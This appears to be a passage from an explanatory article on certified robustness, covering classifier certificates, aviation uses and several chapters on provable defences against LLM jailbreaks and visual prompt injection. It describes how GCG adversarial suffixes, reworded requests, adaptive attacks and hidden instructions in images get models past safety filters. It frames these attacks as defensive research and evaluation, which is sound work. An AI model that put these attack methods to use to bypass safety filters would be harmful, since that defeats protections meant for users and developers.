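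The taxonomy also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation to find the smallest successful change. Certificates for small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes would have been irrelevant to most of these cases.

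Certificates can cover other changes if someone can describe those changes exactly. A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a verifier can bound the network's output over a range of angles. But nobody can write down every change that leaves a picture's meaning the same. Mangal and colleagues reject the idea of using a second network to judge similarity, because an attacker might fool both networks at once.

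### Reading "60% certified accuracy"

Suppose a supplier advertises an image classifier with 60% certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, measured on 10,000 random test images. (The best results on CIFAR-10 are well below 60%.) If the proof accounts for computer arithmetic and preprocessing, the figure supports the statements on the left but not those on the right.

| A buyer may conclude | A buyer may not conclude |
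|---|---|
| On 6,000 test images, the answer is right and stays right if each colour value changes by at most 8 steps. | The other 4,000 images are open to attack. Some may be safe without a proof, and the model may misclassify others even without an attack. |
| No attack of this kind, known or unknown, can reduce accuracy on the test set below 60%. | An attacker has a 40% chance of success. |
| For new images from the same source, the figure is at least 58.5%, with 99% confidence. | The figure holds for a different camera, country or season. |
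| ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255 are covered too, because no single value can then change by more than 8 steps. | Stickers, rotations or changes in lighting are covered. |
| A model with less than 60% accuracy under the same attacks on the same test images is less robust there. | A model with a lower certified accuracy is easier to attack. Its certificates may just be looser. |

The attacker's chance of success depends on who chooses the image. At 60% certified accuracy, a fraudster with five random images to choose from has a 92% chance that at least one isn't both certified and correctly classified. If the system doesn't limit attempts, 60% certified accuracy offers little protection against someone who needs to succeed only once.

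### Uses in aviation

Aviation regulators already demand strong evidence that software is safe, so aviation is a natural place to look for certificates in service. "Certification" there means a regulator's approval, which requires much more than a mathematical bound. The best-studied example is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots or drones of a possible collision. Its decision rules come from a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, but current flight computers have only hundreds of megabytes of memory, so researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. The verifier Reluplex proved ten safety properties for early versions of these networks.

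In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) review this work at the German Aerospace Center. They report that no existing tool for such networks is both complete and scalable, and that nobody has used formal verification to show that a network agrees with the whole table. Their alternative, a Safety Net, runs the network on every entry in the table and stores the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if there is no correction for the current input.

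In Christensen and colleagues' best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the table's entries right and the corrections cover the rest. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It is guaranteed to give the right answer at the points listed in the table, but not between them. The tables they used are also simplified versions, up to 10,000 times smaller than the full specification.

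This guarantee covers correctness as well as stability, because the table specifies the right answer for each entry. No such table exists for photographs. A collision-avoidance system also takes only a few numbers as input, such as distance, angle and speed, so checking every combination on a grid is feasible.

Other aviation work is also at the research or demonstration stage. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, which maintenance staff on the ground would use. The study found that the tools still needed to scale better. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* examined two networks developed by Boeing, and a tutorial, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft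 Braking Distance Estimation*, describes another possible use. None of these sources reports an aircraft in service that relies on a formal robustness certificate for a neural network.

### What NIST says

NIST's taxonomy names three defences against adversarial examples that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It notes that smoothing usually certifies only some of the test inputs. It describes formal verification as having significant potential, but hindered by poor scalability, heavy computational requirements and a limited range of supported operations.

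NIST also compares neural networks with avionics and cryptography, where formal methods have a long history. Even in those fields, high costs have limited their use mainly to applications where regulations require them. Whether they become common for neural networks will depend on whether they can handle current models, including those whose code changes quickly, at an acceptable cost.

### The case for a narrow guarantee

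Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences, but argue that certificates are worth pursuing. Someone who defends a model by testing it against known attacks has to start again whenever a better attack appears. A valid certificate rules out every attack within its threat model, including those not yet invented. No new attack can invalidate the certificates that Cohen and colleagues computed in 2019, except for the small share that may be wrong because the method relies on sampling. Faulty code can still produce false certificates, but fixing the code doesn't require a new defence.

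They also regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. If an invisible change can alter a model's answer, the model can't be robust to any larger set of changes that includes it.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, making certificates "security theater". This is a prediction about users' behaviour based on how researchers present certificates, and they give no example of a user who was misled. The two papers agree on what the mathematics covers. Within that scope, a certificate ends the cycle of attacks and patches. However, an attacker who can no longer use small changes may turn to stickers or rotations, where the cycle continues until someone can certify models against those too.

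## Bounds for language models

Certificates for images assume that an attacker starts from a given picture and changes it slightly, but an attacker can type anything into a large language model. The best-known attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have proved some bounds for text, but most apply to a filter that screens prompts rather than to the model that answers them.

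### Measuring a change to text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed by a small fraction such as 1%, so distortion is usually measured as the number of edits, and the minimal distortion is a whole number.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Changing "This mushroom is edible" to "This mushroom is inedible" takes one word edit and reverses the meaning, while changing it to "You can eat this mushroom" takes five and keeps the meaning. An image certificate assumes that a tiny change leaves the right answer the same, but in text a single edit can change it.

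The simplest way to count the changes between two texts is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their tokens differ. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for text classifiers, uses it. The Hamming distance works for replacements, but adding "Please" at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one place, so almost every position may differ.

The Levenshtein distance avoids this problem by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it is a metric, so it can replace a norm in a Lipschitz bound. It is also symmetric, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses in its certificates. *AdaptDel* (2025) points out that the distance is no longer symmetric if only insertions count. *AdaptDel* certifies classifiers against all three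 kinds of edit by randomly deleting tokens and taking a vote, a discrete analogue of Gaussian smoothing.

Suffix length counts the tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt and ignores changes anywhere else. This matches Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common automated attack that searches for a suffix that makes the model comply.

Embedding distance seems most similar to the norms used for images. A model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and embedding distance measures how far an edit moves these vectors. But an attacker who types text can only use vectors that belong to real tokens. If the nearest other token is 1 away, a certificate with radius 0.5 doesn't protect against any edit. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", may also have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences.

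Even the best edit-distance certificates for ordinary text classifiers cover few edits. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained convolutional networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in Levenshtein distance, counted in characters. Each certificate takes a single run of the network, so the method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. On AG-News, it certified 38.80% of news articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 25% at every distance.

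### Certifying a filter by erasing tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that a jailbreaker doesn't need to hide changes to a prompt from a human reader. They therefore certify against any addition up to a stated length. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To guard against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt and again after erasing the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

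If the filter recognises a prompt P as harmful and an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens, one of the shortened texts is P itself, so the method also rejects the attacked prompt. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts, and it is the same for every d.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The language model Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a smaller network they trained for the task, recognised all 120 of its test requests, but a filter that misses one request in 40 would still get a perfect score on 120 requests about 5% of the time. Harmful requests that the filter misses or that the attacker has reworded have no certificate.

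A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that rejects everything has a certified detection rate of 100%. With d = 20, erase-and-check wrongly rejected about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. Each extra text checked adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly rejected 1% of texts at random, it would reject 19% of safe prompts after checking 21 texts for each. The measured rates are much lower, probably because the shortened texts resemble one another and because Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts.

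Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself. A suffix can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check must still reject the combined prompt if the filter flags the original request as harmful.

The proof also assumes that erasing tokens can restore the original prompt exactly. If a prompt ends in "device" and the attacker adds an "s", the tokeniser may encode "devices" as a single token. Erasing that token removes the whole word, so the filter never checks the original prompt. It would probably still recognise the request, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

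### How the cost depends on where the attacker can write

For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check needs at most 21 filter calls, one for the full prompt and 20 for the shortened versions. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these calls cover about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

Now suppose that the filter receives a prompt of 50 tokens, and up to 3 of them may be insertions from anywhere in the text. If the inserted tokens form one block, the method has to try erasing each of the 50 single tokens, 49 neighbouring pairs and 48 neighbouring triples. With the full prompt, that makes 148 calls. If the inserted tokens may be scattered, it has to try every set of up to three tokens:

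1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 calls.

| Additions to cover | Filter calls for a 50-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 3 tokens, anywhere | 148 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 20,876 |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 18,260,636 |

Protecting against three scattered tokens therefore takes almost a thousand times as many calls as protecting against a 20-token suffix. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, DistilBERT averaged 0.32 seconds per safe prompt for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. It still labelled at least 99.2% of the safe prompts correctly. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, so a user might reasonably defend only against suffixes.

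Checking only a random 30% of the shortened texts caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. This version has no certificate, because it may skip the text with exactly the suffix removed.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption behind its guarantee

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends the model itself. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A separate test classifies each reply as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies in the majority.

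The method relies on the fragility of GCG's suffixes. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. For the guarantee, they assume that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning the jailbreak fails if and only if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed.

Let α be the probability that one altered copy doesn't produce a jailbreak. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies are safe, which happens with probability

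Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose that a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and that SmoothLLM changes 24 characters per copy. If the suffix fails after 6 changes, α is about 97.8%, because that is how often at least 6 of the 24 changes land in the suffix. With ten copies, the chance of a jailbreak is then less than one in 40 million.

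The formula gives the chance of stopping a particular suffix that is already known to be fragile. It is not a lower bound on distortion, because an attacker can look for a suffix that isn't fragile. If a suffix still works in 60% of the altered copies, voting helps the attacker, because a single copy gives a safe reply 40% of the time and a vote among ten copies does so only 37% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion parameters, and concluded that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the success rate of the attacks fell gradually and didn't drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2, it roughly followed the curve

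0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of changed characters. They therefore assume only that a suffix works with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. In one example they set k = 6 and ε = 5%, and recommend ten copies to stop at least 95% of attacks.

The relaxed assumption is more realistic, but the value of ε comes from existing attacks. The curve also averages over many suffixes, but the formula needs a limit for each one. If 5% of suffixes survived every change and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 5%, and no number of copies would stop the surviving suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random copies, and acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other models or attacks.

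SmoothLLM runs the language model N times per prompt, ten in this example. Robey and colleagues report a modest but non-negligible loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

### Smoothing a safety detector

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, avoid assumptions about the attack. They certify a detector of harmful prompts with the worst-case reasoning of Cohen and colleagues, but randomly mask or replace tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise.

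The version with masks is easy to derive. Suppose that each token is hidden with probability β, and that the detector flags a harmful prompt in a share p of the masked copies. An attacker replaces d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, all d positions are hidden, so the attack has no effect there. In the worst case the detector fails on all the other copies, and the share it flags is still at least

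p − (1 − β^d).

If the system rejects a prompt when the detector flags at least half of its copies, this number must be at least 0.5. Since p can't exceed 1, β^d must also be at least 0.5. Certifying even one replaced token therefore requires hiding at least half of the prompt. With 90% of the tokens hidden, the method can certify at most six replacements, and certifying six requires the detector to flag at least 96.9% of the copies while seeing only about one token in ten.

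Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p, replacing tokens with random ones never gives a smaller certificate than masking them. With random tokens, they certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on AdvBench. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, with changes limited to a suffix region, the average was 6.41. They estimate p from random copies of the prompt, which takes many more detector runs than the 21 calls of erase-and-check. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 96.9%, a user needs more than 200 copies, even if the detector flags them all. A lower rejection threshold would give larger certificates but also more false alarms.

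These distances are larger than they look. Chen and colleagues point out that a 20-token suffix is long enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one. A perfect detector should then change its answer, so a certificate that covers every suffix of that length would be undesirable.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger average certificate of 14.6 tokens, although its copies keep 70% of the tokens in the user's text. The paper's proof rules this out. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the top class to lead the other by more than 1 − 2ρ in probability, but the proof gives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ). For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because two probabilities cannot differ by more than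 1.

A detector that flags every text unless it contains one particular trigger word is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. On a harmful prompt without the trigger, its lead is 1, more than the 0.4 that the theorem requires for one changed token. But if the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote changes to "safe". The correct certificate at this setting is zero tokens. Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. The error in the proof doesn't affect that measurement, but the measurement covers only the attack they ran.

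### Suppressing injected content in images

Some language models also accept images, and an attacker can alter an image almost invisibly so that the model follows hidden instructions. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions to counter this attack, known as visual prompt injection. The model converts an image into a sequence of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues masked a few neighbouring tokens at a time, the masking had no effect on the attack at most positions, but masking certain short stretches stopped it.

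Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, looks for the important image tokens by using a gradient to measure how strongly each one affects the length of the model's last internal vector before the first word of the reply. It then sets the top 5% of tokens to zero. The defence increases the average time per reply from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and hardly affects performance on ordinary tasks.

The defence cut the average success rate of one set of attacks from 90.54% to 0% on Qwen2-VL and from 99.64% to 1.27% on LLaVA-v1.5. It did worse in a separate test where the attacker's reply began with the same word as the model's normal reply. In that test, 24.55% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 30.91% when the researchers used an ordinary gradient of the output.

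These figures are attack success rates, and the paper derives no lower bound on distortion from them. Its main theorem shows that the score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full objective, provided the model is close to linear around the image and the attack succeeds with the same first word. The theorem has an error term that grows with the size of the image change, and it doesn't limit what an attacker can do after the masking. An attacker who knows the defence could try to steer the mask towards harmless tokens, as with the LIME-based masks discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. Chen and colleagues tested published deterministic defences for language models with adaptive attacks, and most had almost no robustness.

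### What counts as progress

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and people disagree. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that this vagueness holds the field back, and that robustness research on language models needs simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which such judges were only slightly better than guessing. Some benchmarks also count copyright violations as failures of robustness, even when developers never trained the model to avoid copying text.

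They also found that one of the usual checks for gradient masking, which is to run an attack with no limit on the change, does not work for language models. Automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the prompt, and skilled people do better. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for images.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm separately rather than covering the whole problem in every study. They also recommend using open models that others can re-examine and maintaining shared leaderboards. Erase-and-check fits this approach well because it has a precise threat model and a false-alarm rate that anyone can measure. But a jailbreaker who can't use a suffix may reword the request instead, so progress on a measurable problem may not make a chatbot much harder to misuse.

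There may also be limits that no defence can overcome. In the NIST article *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to establish information-theoretic limits on the robustness of AI security and alignment, and argues that responsible adoption requires preparing for them. Such general limits can't contradict a correct proof about a narrower problem. For example, erase-and-check still rejects every prompt made by adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a request its filter flags as harmful, provided the original tokens stay intact.
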